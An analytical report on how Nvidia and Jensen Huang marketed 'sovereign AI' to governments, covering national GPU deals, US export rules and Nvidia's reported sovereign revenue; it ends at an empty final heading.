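# How Jensen Huang and Nvidia sold "sovereign AI" to governments, 2023–2025

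## What Huang told governments, and how the phrase spread

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train and run large AI models. It also sells the networking equipment and software that join thousands of GPUs into one machine, and it calls a data centre that houses such a machine an "AI factory". Jensen Huang founded the company in 1993, according to the speaker's biography in Webex's *The AI Factory*, and is its president and chief executive. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he gave up that post in November 2026 and regained it less than two weeks later, on 23 November.

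From late 2023 Huang told one government after another that every country needs "sovereign AI". Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, posted on Nvidia's blog on 28 February 2024, defines the term as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. The definition does not specify what counts as a nation's own. Lee's examples, from France, Italy, India, Japan and Singapore, include supercomputers that belong to local firms but run on chips Nvidia designed. A country can therefore have sovereign AI in Nvidia's sense while still buying the most important part, the chips, from Nvidia.

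### Before Dubai

The idea is older than Huang's use of it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces it to "internet sovereignty", a term from a 2010 Chinese government white paper. The term meant that a state should rule over the internet within its borders and that companies should process its residents' data inside the country. The exact phrase "sovereign AI" first appears in the news database Nexis Uni in a WalesOnline article dated 22 February 2023, nine months before Huang's earliest well-known use. Huang was also not the only technology executive with the message. Two days before the Dubai talk, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had already urged countries to acquire "some sovereign capability" in AI and encouraged India to set up national computing centres and shared data sets.

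Nvidia dates its work with governments to 2019, when, by Lee's account, it began a programme called AI Nations. It is unclear whether the company spoke of sovereignty then. Two undated biographies of Keith Strier, who led the programme, describe it differently. The OECD's *Keith Strier* describes him as responsible for "commercial business and strategic partnerships" with foreign governments. Nvidia's *Keith Strier* describes the programme as helping governments "build sovereign AI capabilities". Nvidia probably began selling to governments before it adopted the "sovereign AI" label, though neither biography proves this.

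On 17 November 2023 Huang spoke by video to ai-PULSE, a Paris conference hosted by the French cloud company Scaleway. He said AI was entering a "second wave", driven by its adoption across industries and by a recognition that, in the words Nvidia published, "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Scaleway was already an Nvidia customer, with a new cluster of 1,016 H100 GPUs.

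Huang gave his audience a name for something they already wanted, and offered them a supplier. Scaleway's *The Best quotes from ai-PULSE 2023* reports that the French digital minister spoke of a digital war that France could still win. The telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel called for "French AI imperialism". Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, said clients had complained that they could choose only American services.

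Four days later, Nvidia used the phrase with investors on its earnings call of 21 November. The Stack's *NVIDIA sees a sovereign AI infrastructure race* credited Huang with the key passage, but MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* attributes it to Colette Kress, the chief financial officer. Kress first told analysts about new American export controls, which required licences for Nvidia's best chips in China and some other markets, including certain countries in the Middle East. The affected destinations had supplied 20 to 25 percent of data-centre revenue. She expected those sales to fall sharply and growth elsewhere to more than make up for it. She then said many countries were "awakening to the need to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure", named India and France, and forecast a market worth billions of dollars. Kress did not present the new customers as replacements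 for the lost ones; only the order of her remarks suggests it.

In the six months before his Dubai talk, Huang met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, Nvidia's account of the talk.

### The Dubai conversation, argument by argument

Huang gave the fullest statement of the pitch on 12 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, where Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), interviewed him on stage. Al Olama opened by asking how many GPUs seven trillion dollars would buy. "Apparently all the GPUs," Huang replied. The Circuit's *Jensen Huang* (2024), a report of the same day, fairly called the performance "a strong sales pitch", but Huang also made a series of connected arguments. *Full Interview*, a machine-made transcript from the company Fireflies, records them in order.

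Huang began by talking about a new industrial revolution and how fast computers were improving. He then based his case for sovereign AI on data. A country's data "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history", he said, according to Scaria's report on the session for the news site Zawya. Huang argued that the country owns that data, so it must refine it and own the resulting "national intelligence".

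The premise is partly right, because a model learns from the text its developers give it and performs worse in a language with little text in the training set. But the state, the "you" in Huang's sentence, doesn't own most of the data. Newspapers own their archives, hospitals hold their patients' records, and much of what people have written in any language is on the public web, where foreign developers can collect it as easily as local ones. For the premise to support a national programme, the state needs a legal right to the data or a way to persuade its owners to share it. Even then, the argument is only about data and doesn't yet establish a need for chips.

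Huang makes the step to machines in his next sentence: "You cannot allow that to be done by other people." He conflates three kinds of ownership, and separating them helps show what that step requires.

- Data is the text, speech, images and records that go into training. A government controls it through law and contract.
- A model is what training produces, in practice a large file of numbers called weights. Whoever holds the file can copy it, move it to another data centre and run it there.
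- Hardware is the GPUs and the building around them, which do the calculations during training and again each time someone uses the model.

A country can have any one of these without the others. A ministry can train a model on GPUs rented abroad and bring the weights home. A country with many GPUs of its own can use them to run a model that an American company trained on data the company chose.

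Nvidia was itself selling the split version, in which the customer owned the data and the model but not the machine. On the November earnings call, as The Stack reported, Huang said that companies "can't afford to outsource their intelligence", which is the Dubai argument applied to companies instead of states. He proposed that they rent Nvidia's DGX Cloud service, which was then available for this purpose only on Microsoft's cloud. Customers would bring their data, build a custom model with Nvidia's engineers, and keep the model.

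So the ban on "other people" supports buying hardware only if the danger lies in where the machine is or who operates it. Such dangers do exist, since a foreign court can order a cloud company to hand over data and a foreign government can have a service cut off. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University policy brief, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) describe protection from foreign authorities as central to Nvidia's current offer of local hosting run by a domestic telecoms company. In Dubai, Huang argued on cultural grounds and left out these risks, although they make a better case for a domestic data centre.

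Huang made his remarks about data at the end of his answer to Al Olama, who had asked whether the world would divide into countries that can afford GPUs and countries that cannot. He began that answer by claiming that computing had improved a million-fold in ten years, so that the cost of buying a supercomputer was now "really negligible". Asked next what he would do as president of a small developing nation, he said that building AI infrastructure "is not that costly" and "also not that hard", because a country can buy the computers off the shelf.

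Huang gave no price. His argument also holds only if models stay the same size while the machines improve, and by Nvidia's own figures the models were growing. A million-fold gain in computing over ten years is about fourfold a year, but Kress had told investors in November that large language models were growing tenfold every year. If both figures are right, the machine for training a leading model gets at least two and a half times more expensive each year, even as each calculation gets cheaper. "Not that costly" can be true of a modest model for one language, which may be all that a small country wants, but not of keeping up with the leading developers.

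Huang urged governments to build "as fast as you can", but when chips improve this quickly, a buyer who waits a year gets far more for the same money. Buying now makes sense only if going a year without the machine would hurt the country more than the better chips would help it, and Huang offered nothing to show that it would.

"Off the shelf" was also an odd thing to say in the Gulf that month, because Nvidia needed an American licence to sell its best chips to certain countries in the region. BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024), a Reuters story, reported that Nvidia had been working with Middle Eastern customers to obtain licences and that Huang did not discuss this on stage.

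When Al Olama asked for a single application to start with, Huang named infrastructure instead. He said that countries build farms to produce food and generators to produce energy, so to produce AI they should build AI infrastructure. World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024) summarised the advice as building infrastructure first rather than beginning with a specific application. That order is convenient for a company that sells infrastructure, but it is risky for a government, which can't tell how much infrastructure it needs until it has decided what to use it for. The farm comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because Gulf states import most of their food and manage the risk with stockpiles and several suppliers.

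Huang came to a use for the infrastructure only after he had discussed the infrastructure itself. The "first thing that I would do", he said, was to put the country's language and cultural data into "your own large language model". Of his premises, this one comes closest to justifying a purchase, because training and running a model takes GPUs. The number depends on whether a country trains a model from scratch or adapts an existing open model to its language, a choice Huang did not discuss. Training from scratch takes a great deal of computing, far more than adapting. Later in the same conversation, he called the release of Llama 2, Meta's open model, the most important event of the previous year for AI researchers in the region. A country that agreed with him might start by adapting Llama 2, which would take only a small order of GPUs.

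Huang also made two arguments that get less attention. Without naming anyone, he said that "some interests" wanted to frighten people about AI so that others would do nothing and rely on those interests, and that it would be a huge mistake if only two or three people in the world could build AI. Both arguments suit Nvidia commercially, because it can sell more GPUs when more organisations build their own models.

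The other was about rivals. Al Olama asked whether AI would keep running on GPUs, and Huang listed the chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had designed for themselves. He said Nvidia's was "the only platform that's available to everybody on any platform". The earlier steps in the argument are at most reasons to buy chips of some kind, and this is the first reason to buy Nvidia's in particular. But he left out AMD, which also sells data-centre GPUs to any buyer. His evidence was that Nvidia's chips are in every cloud, which also means that a government can rent them instead of buying its own.

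Al Olama raised none of this. "We completely subscribe to that vision," he said, adding that it was why the UAE was already building language models and computing capacity. When Huang praised Llama 2, the minister promoted Falcon, the UAE's own open model. Like the Paris audience, he had started this work before Huang made his pitch.

### From a slogan to a product line

Lee's definition appeared sixteen days after Huang spoke in Dubai. It added productivity, cybersecurity, climate and the upkeep of indigenous languages to the arguments about culture and language. The post also gave more practical advice for buyers than anything Huang said on stage, describing two ways for a state to obtain computing power. A state could run a cloud together with a state-owned telecoms company or utility, or sponsor a local cloud firm that serves public and private users.

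Meinhardt and colleagues date the phrase's worldwide spread to these weeks and call Huang and Nvidia "a primary driver and beneficiary" of it. The phrase lost what precision it had as it spread. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* describes Chile and Taiwan pursuing sovereignty through homegrown open models, France and Brazil through regulatory oversight, and Britain through a £500 million unit meant to serve growth and national security. Only some of these aims require buying many GPUs.

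In June 2025 Huang took the pitch to London, Paris and Berlin. He still argued that each region has its own language, knowledge and history, so each nation should develop and own its AI. European politics had changed, however, and CTV News' *Nvidia’s pitch for sovereign AI resonates with EU leaders* linked the warmer reception to unease about dependence on a few American technology companies and to friction with President Trump. Nvidia is also an American company, and its chips fall under American export rules, but it had an advantage over the cloud giants because it could offer Europeans a machine to own instead of a service to rent.

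At the Paris keynote that month, under the heading "Sovereign Models", Nvidia also presented Nemotron, a family of open models that developers can tune to local needs. Huang said users could then get answers "in the language, in the culture, in the sensibility of your country". He had told countries in Dubai to make their own language model, and now they could start with one of Nvidia's. This makes the project cheaper and means that Nvidia supplies the starting model as well as the chips.

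By January 2026 Huang's tone was softer. He spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Laurence Fink of the investment company BlackRock. *Jensen Huang Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that he compared AI to electricity and roads and called language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource". He said countries could import AI, but now argued for building it at home because open models had made training much easier, so countries could achieve a lot with local expertise. He invited them to "get involved" rather than repeating his prohibition of 2024. The comparison with electricity has the same weakness as the one with farms, since a country can have a reliable supply without owning every power station that provides it.

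### Nvidia edits its own record

Later in 2026 Nvidia began to remove the word "sovereign" from some of its older writing. A stored copy of the Nvidia blog shows that on 23 June its account of the Dubai talk still had the headline "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". By 22 August Nvidia had changed the headline to "Every Country Needs AI". In the body, it had changed "described sovereign AI" to "described AI adapted for each country". It left Huang's quotations unchanged, including the one about owning your own data. The new wording changes the claim, because the original was about who owns the result, and a foreign company can adapt an AI for a country while keeping control of it.

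Nvidia's July 2026 post *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* reuses much of Lee's 2024 article, in places sentence by sentence, but drops the word "sovereign". "Sovereign AI clouds" became "AI clouds", and "sovereign foundation models" became "foundation models". The AI Nations programme, described in 2024 as helping countries build "sovereign AI capabilities", was now described as having helped them build "AI ecosystems and workforce". The four parts of the definition stayed almost the same: national infrastructure, data, talent and business networks. Calista Redmond, Nvidia's vice president for global AI initiatives, listed nearly the same four in an undated interview, Capgemini's *Building national AI capability*, but called them "national AI capability". Redmond also said it was a misconception that such capability means building everything alone.

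Nvidia reworded only some of its pages. In late August its pages on the 2023 Paris remarks and the 2025 Paris keynote still contained "sovereign AI" and "Sovereign Models", and the programme it posted for its October conference in Berlin listed a segment with "Sovereign" in the title. Nvidia gave no reason on any of the reworded pages. At the Berlin event, the company announced a "full-stack" option for "sovereign" AI, which combined its chips with a new family of open-weight models (Basu, 2026, *"I am giving you money!" Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI*).

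## How a sale to a country works

Huang pitched to presidents and ministers, but ministries seldom order chips from Nvidia. More often, a company in the country buys a machine that a server maker has built around Nvidia's chips, then rents time on it to public bodies, universities and firms. The payer, the owner and the user can be three different parties, and some can switch away from Nvidia much more easily than others.

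### One sale, from the president's order to the users

Kazakhstan's national supercomputer is a small deal, but the people involved have described most of its steps. It began with the government's political goal, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s Bid For AI Sovereignty* (2025), of leading its region in AI and protecting the Kazakh language, which makes up about three in every 10,000 pages of Common Crawl, a public archive of web text that developers use for training. Huang had proposed something similar in Dubai.

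In Kazakhstan, the state was the buyer. A state company carried out the project on the president's directive, with support from the ministry for AI, according to National Information Technologies' *National Supercomputer*. The machine went into the ministry's data centre. The government waived customs duty and value-added tax on the equipment, according to The Astana Times' *Supercomputer With NVIDIA Chips Arrives in Kazakhstan*. When a state buys for itself, such a waiver mostly moves money between public accounts, whereas it would subsidise a private company importing the same machine.

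Before it placed the order, Kazakhstan could have chosen another supplier. Dion Wiggins of the language-technology company Omniscien told The Diplomat that Huawei's chips were not yet as good as Nvidia's but were "good enough". Now that the machine is installed, switching would require buying a second one and adapting the software.

The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the servers for Kazakhstan's cluster, and Presight, part of the G42 group in the UAE, helped design it, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*. The government counts 64 servers, which would hold 512 GPUs at eight each, but National Information Technologies lists 496 GPUs. Nvidia normally sells directly to the server maker in such deals, so it can equip a national project without a contract with the country.

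When the machine was launched on 9 July 2025, the digital minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, explained who would use it. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's New Supercomputer Marks Breakthrough in National Tech Independence* reports that startups, universities, research institutes and government agencies pay nothing. Established technology firms and foreign companies that move to Kazakhstan get a discount, and other foreign users pay the commercial rate. The state therefore covers most of the running costs unless paying customers sign up. Many of the local users previously rented from Amazon or Google and could go back, though free access gives them a good reason to stay. Madiyev also said that Kazakh specialists would gradually take full control of operations, so they did not have it at launch.

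Kazakhstan got its first two national language models before the new computer arrived, although Huang had put that use first in Dubai. Nazarbayev University unveiled KazLLM in December 2024. Two months later, a team led from a university in Abu Dhabi released Sherkala, which adapts Meta's open Llama model to Kazakh. Later models may well need the new computer.

### When a telecoms company buys

In most of Nvidia's other deals, a company fills the role that the state filled in Kazakhstan. Nvidia's 2024 post described two routes, through a state-owned operator or a sponsored local cloud firm. Nvidia was still describing both in July 2026, as Tarre reported in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (2026).

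Telecoms operators are convenient partners because they already have buildings, power, cables and a national regulator. Meinhardt and colleagues describe operators installing Nvidia's GPU clusters in their existing data centres and 5G networks. Ooredoo of Qatar is working with Nvidia on AI factories across the Middle East, and Telconet in Ecuador has deployed an AI factory for local uses such as urban safety. Nvidia also has reason to court operators because its biggest customers, the American hyperscalers, are designing rival chips.

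The operator pays for and owns the machine. It also carries the main commercial risk, because GPUs lose value quickly whether or not anyone rents them. The government may contribute a grant, a tax break or a promise to be a customer, or it may offer only public support, such as sending a minister to the opening.

A ministry that rents can move to another provider when its contract ends. The operator is much less free, because moving to AMD or Intel would require new hardware and, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, extensive rewriting of code. This is awkward for a government that takes the word "sovereign" seriously, because it controls the machine only if it buys, and buying takes away much of its freedom to change supplier. Such a government can also go through a hyperscaler, which has more bargaining power with Nvidia than a small country does.

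The operator increasingly buys a complete installation. Nvidia used to sell mainly components, and a customer had to find the servers, networking, cooling and software and make them work together. The AI factory is a predesigned package of all of these. This helps a country with few specialist engineers, but it also means that one company has chosen nearly every part.

Meinhardt and colleagues report that some AI factories can be deployed in as little as 90 days. The Kazakh case makes this plausible for installing the equipment, since the cluster launched 51 days after the ministry announced its arrival. But the project as a whole had been due the year before, so it was late despite the quick assembly.

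The capacity's final users are public bodies. Tarre lists Nvidia's examples, which include a Brazilian public prosecutor's office that searches justice records with AI from the local company Widelabs, and the French economy and finance ministry, which processes documents with software agents. Nvidia credits the French system with saving €2 million for 10,000 employees. That is €200 per employee, which would be a modest return if the ministry had to justify its own data centre, but perhaps a good one if it pays only for the computing it uses.

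### The first buyers

The deals that Lee listed in February 2024 were mostly of this commercial kind, and they were at very different stages.

Scaleway, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, is the only buyer for which Lee gave a number. It was building its cluster of 1,016 GPUs from 127 of Nvidia's DGX H100 systems, which hold eight each.

In Italy, the telecoms company Fastweb had announced that it would build the country's most powerful DGX supercomputer and use it to train a language model in Italian. Companies, startups and public administrations could then develop applications on it. Fastweb belonged to Swisscom, and the Swiss government owns most of Swisscom. The Italian machine on a list of sovereign AI projects was therefore ultimately controlled by another state, though that may not matter much between Italy and Switzerland.

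In India, the industrial group Tata was building a large installation with Nvidia's GH200 chips, and another group, Reliance, was going to develop a language model for the country's many languages. The government's role was to encourage private investment in computing and to train people. In Japan, public-private partnerships gave companies such as SoftBank an incentive to work with Nvidia. SoftBank was working with it on a platform for mobile networks and a chain of AI factories. Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms company, was building AI factories across Southeast Asia, so its machines would serve several countries besides Singapore.

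Only one project on the list, the upgrade of Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre with H100 GPUs, was clearly a public purchase for public use. It was also the most traditional, because governments were buying supercomputers for their scientists long before anyone called this sovereign AI.

### The deals of 2025

Announcements became much larger in 2025. The table gives what the parties themselves announced, with Scaleway's cluster for comparison.

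| Country | Buyer or operator | Announced | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Scaleway | 2023 | 1,016 GPUs |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, owned by the state's investment fund | May 2025 | 18,000 chips at first, several hundred thousand within five years |
| UAE | G42 as builder, OpenAI and Oracle as operators | May 2025 | 1 gigawatt of power, the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| France | Mistral, a developer of language models | June 2025 | 18,000 "Grace Blackwell systems" in a first phase |
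| Germany | Deutsche Telekom | June 2025 | 10,000 GPUs |
| United Kingdom | Nscale, Microsoft, CoreWeave | September 2025 | Up to 120,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 |
| South Korea | The government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai, Naver | October 2025 | More than 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 of them for the government |

Even the German project, the smallest of the new ones with a known chip count, has ten times as many GPUs as Scaleway's. The difference in computing power is larger, because one of the newer Blackwell GPUs does more than twice as many calculations per second as an H100. Not every national prestige project grew, though, since Kazakhstan's machine, also from 2025, has about half as many GPUs as Scaleway's.

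The figure of 18,000 Grace Blackwell "systems" for Mistral must refer to chips rather than racks. Nvidia's largest Grace Blackwell system is a rack of 72 GPUs that draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 18,000 of them would hold 1.3 million GPUs and need more than two gigawatts, about the output of two nuclear reactors. Nvidia also sells Grace Blackwell as a module with two GPUs, which would make the total 36,000 GPUs, but 18,000 is the safer reading.

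The German project is the most definite. In November 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia said it would be in Munich, start in early 2026 and cost €1 billion. That is about €100,000 per GPU, including the building, power and networking, although Huang had said in Dubai that AI infrastructure is "not that costly". Deutsche Telekom is legally a private-sector company, but the German state is its largest shareholder.

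Most of the other totals are intentions. "Up to 120,000" commits nobody to a particular number, and a five-year plan for several hundred thousand chips can change every year. The British total also included Microsoft and CoreWeave, American companies that are hard to describe as sovereign buyers. OpenAI has already shelved one British project, Stargate UK, which Meinhardt and colleagues call a sharp blow to Britain's sovereign AI ambitions. OpenAI was to use as many as 8,000 GPUs at first and perhaps 31,000 later, in data centres run by Nscale. Britain could lose the project this way because the demand was to come from a foreign tenant rather than the state.

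Kazakhstan has signed a further package, which its government values at $10 billion, with Firebird, a young AI cloud company. Two of the items listed on the Prime Minister's website set terms for cooperation but are not orders for chips. One is a "strategic cooperation agreement" between Firebird and the AI ministry, which sets up a framework. The other is a "binding term sheet" with the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, which is firmer but covers the technical and organisational outline of the cooperation.

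At least some of the machines are running. Kazakhstan's has been in use since July 2025. Firebird opened a data centre in Armenia in August 2026 with hardware from Dell. NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* calls it the largest in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Meinhardt and colleagues treat the German cloud as launched.

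The same researchers made the best available count of countries. As of June 2026 they found 25, from Ecuador to Vietnam, where Nvidia had led or supported the establishment of AI factories. They included a project only if Nvidia or an official partner used the term "AI factory", and left out ordinary GPU clusters and data centres. The count therefore depends on Nvidia's branding and can miss a large cluster that goes by another name. It also gives a small AI factory the same weight as a huge one. It is a fair measure of how far the product has spread, but a poor measure of how many chips countries have bought. Stanford's institute, which published the count, discloses that it has received money from Nvidia and several other companies in the study, and says that none of them controls its research.

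### Washington's part in the sale

American export controls apply to Nvidia's best products wherever they go, and selling them to many countries requires approval from the US Commerce Department. A buyer with money, a building and a signed contract may therefore still not get its chips.

Kazakhstan's supercomputer was due in 2024, but in March 2025 The Diplomat reported that American restrictions on Nvidia's chips had delayed it. Presight declined to comment, and the Kazakh ministry was unavailable. Meinhardt and colleagues repeat the account but cite the same article, so they don't add independent evidence.

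Madiyev's own account supports it, though. He said that a new American quota, introduced in January 2025, had allowed Kazakhstan to import the GPUs without a special licence, and that his government had hurried to complete delivery before stricter rules began in May. He was evidently describing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, so Kazakhstan had hurried to meet a deadline that Washington then dropped. Madiyev had an interest in presenting his ministry as quick and clever, but the order of events fits his account. The chips were stuck under the old rules and arrived within months of the new ones.

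The Gulf companies Humain and G42 announced their projects in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not authorise exports to them until November, when it allowed each company up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. That is more than enough for Humain's first phase, but far short of the several hundred thousand chips it plans to use overall.

The Armenian project depended on a licence too. Constantin (2026) argues in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* that the licence matters more than the number of GPUs. The senior American diplomat in Armenia attended the opening alongside the prime minister, which fits that reading. Madiyev, by then Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, also attended.

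On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, changed the rules again. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule and sets new conditions for foreign buyers. The rule is already in force, although the public can comment on it until January 2027.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on where the buyer is located. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, which together include Kazakhstan, Armenia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It also removes several of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions, so the route that Madiyev described is probably closed.

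The bureau now also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. The requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while Singtel, one of Nvidia's original examples of sovereign AI, needs one. Whatever the security reasons, the rule gives American cloud companies an advantage over the local firms that Nvidia's pitch encourages governments to support.

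The other main condition concerns who rents the machine. Sellers now need a licence anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the condition is meant to stop such companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using computers in third countries. Online shops and social media companies can still rent capacity for their recommendation systems.

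Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of either chip. Kazakhstan could rent its entire machine to Chinese companies and stay below the limit. Scaleway could not rent out all 1,016 of its GPUs this way, and the German cloud would reach the limit by renting out a small fraction of its capacity.

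This condition continues to apply to the chips after the sale. An owner that later starts serving such customers then needs a licence, and data centres that already served them in November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Nvidia had told governments in July that models hosted and operated locally can be subject only to local laws and policies, as Tarre reported. That may be true of the data and the model, but American law still limits who may rent capacity in a large data centre full of Nvidia's chips.

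## What Nvidia reported to investors

Nvidia has given figures for its sovereign AI sales mainly in quarterly earnings calls, in the prepared remarks of Kress, its chief financial officer. The figures are round numbers, and more than half are forecasts. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from early 2025 to January 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Period | Forecast or result |
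|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2023 | Kress | A multibillion-dollar opportunity | Next few years | Forecast |
| May 2024 | Kress | High single-digit billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Forecast |
| August 2024 | Kress | Low double-digit billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Forecast |
| 27 August 2025 | Kress | Over $20 billion, more than double the year before | Fiscal 2026 | Forecast |
| February 2026 | Kress | Over $30 billion, more than triple the year before | Fiscal 2026 | Result |
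| 20 May 2026 | Kress | Up more than 80% on a year earlier, with no dollar amount | First quarter of fiscal 2027 | Result |
| 26 August 2026 | Kress | Sovereign and several other customer groups together "will represent roughly half" of data-centre business | Not specified | Forecast |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia's written results | $47.5 billion from all data-centre customers except hyperscalers | Third quarter of fiscal 2027 | Result |

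The November 2023 claim described an "opportunity", meaning the size of a market that Nvidia hoped to sell into, and rivals could take some of it. In the next four claims, starting in May 2024, Kress forecast Nvidia's own revenue for a particular year, which investors could later compare with the result.

### How the forecasts turned out

Kress's later comparisons give a good idea of sovereign revenue in fiscal 2025. If it more than tripled to a little over $30 billion in fiscal 2026, it must have been about $10 billion or slightly less the year before. Companies usually quote the highest round number they can truthfully claim, so "over $30 billion" probably means less than $35 billion, and "more than triple" probably means less than three and a half times. On those assumptions, sovereign revenue in fiscal 2025 was between $8.6 billion and $11.7 billion.

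Her August 2025 forecast points to the same amount. According to FactSet's corrected transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she said Nvidia was on track for over $20 billion in sovereign AI revenue that year, "more than double than that of last year". Fiscal 2025 had ended seven months earlier, so she already knew that year's total.

Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue in fiscal 2025 matched or beat the forecast Kress gave investors in May 2024. It either just reached the "low double-digit billions" she forecast in August 2024 or fell slightly short.

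The result for fiscal 2026 was about 50% higher than Kress had forecast with only five months of the year left. She may have been cautious. Nvidia may also have counted more kinds of customers as sovereign in February than it had in August. Investors can't rule that out without a definition of the category.

### Sovereign AI's share of revenue

Total revenue also grew very quickly, so the share rose less steeply than the dollar amount.

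| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI revenue | About $10 billion (inferred) | Over $30 billion |
| Nvidia's total revenue | $130.5 billion | About $216 billion |
| Sovereign AI's share | About 8% | About 14% |

Under the range of assumptions above, the share for fiscal 2025 could be 7 to 9 percent. Stanford HAI also gives about 14 percent for fiscal 2026.

Sovereign customers accounted for a larger share of Nvidia's growth than of its total revenue. Annual revenue rose by $85 billion, and they supplied roughly $20 billion of that increase, or nearly a quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 54 percent instead of 65 percent, which is still very fast.

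Sovereign AI made up 15 or 16 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026, which was about $194 billion. That figure leaves out gaming chips and car computers, which are part of total revenue but have little to do with national AI projects. China and the other destinations under new American restrictions had supplied a larger share, 20 to 25 percent, before November 2023, when Kress first told investors about sovereign AI. In dollars, though, sovereign revenue was substantial even compared with the losses in China. It averaged at least $7.5 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026, while sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had been selling to China, fell by $4 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025.

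### Which sales count as sovereign

On the August 2025 call, Kress defined sovereign AI almost exactly as Nvidia's blog does, as something a country can do. This definition doesn't give an accountant a rule for sorting customers. It leaves unclear whether the buyer must be a government, whether a private company qualifies if a minister supports its project, and whether a foreign company qualifies if its data centre is in the country concerned.

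Her examples don't settle it either. One was Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer for research in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling, which would count as "sovereign" under almost any meaning of the word. The other was a European Union plan to invest €20 billion in 20 AI factories. That money would come from Nvidia's potential customers, and Nvidia would receive only part of it.

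Most of the sovereign AI revenue in fiscal 2026 probably came from projects that got less publicity, from customers with a looser connection to a government, or from both. At the German cloud's price of about €100,000 per GPU, $30 billion would pay for about 260,000 GPUs, and the real number must be higher because Nvidia receives only part of what such a project costs. The German cloud and the first phases of Mistral's project in France and Humain's in Saudi Arabia add up to about 46,000 chips. Britain and South Korea announced far larger totals, but only in September and October 2025, and the British companies have until the end of 2026 to install theirs.

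Telecoms operators and neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out GPUs, are the hardest customers to classify. In August 2025 Kress listed cloud providers, neoclouds, enterprises and "sovereigns" as separate sources of growth, but many of the companies in national AI projects belong to at least two of these groups. For example, the three buyers in the British announcement of September 2025 were the hyperscaler Microsoft and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nscale. Nvidia could reasonably count all of those GPUs as sovereign, or only Nscale's, or none.

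If an operator's order appears in both a figure for sovereign customers and one for AI clouds, the two figures will add up to more than Nvidia earned from those customers. This doesn't mean that Nvidia counts the order twice in its total revenue. The sovereign figure also doesn't show investors how much demand comes from governments and how much from companies that hope to rent out GPUs at a profit.

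Nvidia's revenue by country can't be used to check its sovereign AI total. In the July 2025 quarter, Nvidia billed 22 percent of its revenue, about $10 billion, to Singapore, which was one of its first examples of a country pursuing sovereign AI. That is as much as all sovereign customers had spent in fiscal 2025. But Kress explained that customers had centralised their invoicing in Singapore, and that more than 99 percent of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States. Revenue by country can also understate sovereign sales, because when an American server maker such as HPE buys GPUs for a foreign government's supercomputer, Nvidia's direct customer is American. To calculate a sovereign total, Nvidia has to decide who the real customer is for each sale, and outsiders can't reproduce those decisions.

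Nvidia's auditors did not check its decision to classify about $10 billion of its sales as sovereign. The company's audited accounts for fiscal 2025 divide the business into two segments, Compute & Networking and Graphics, and neither separates governments from other buyers. The auditors examined revenue as a whole, so there is no reason to doubt that Nvidia made the sales.

### The new categories of 2026

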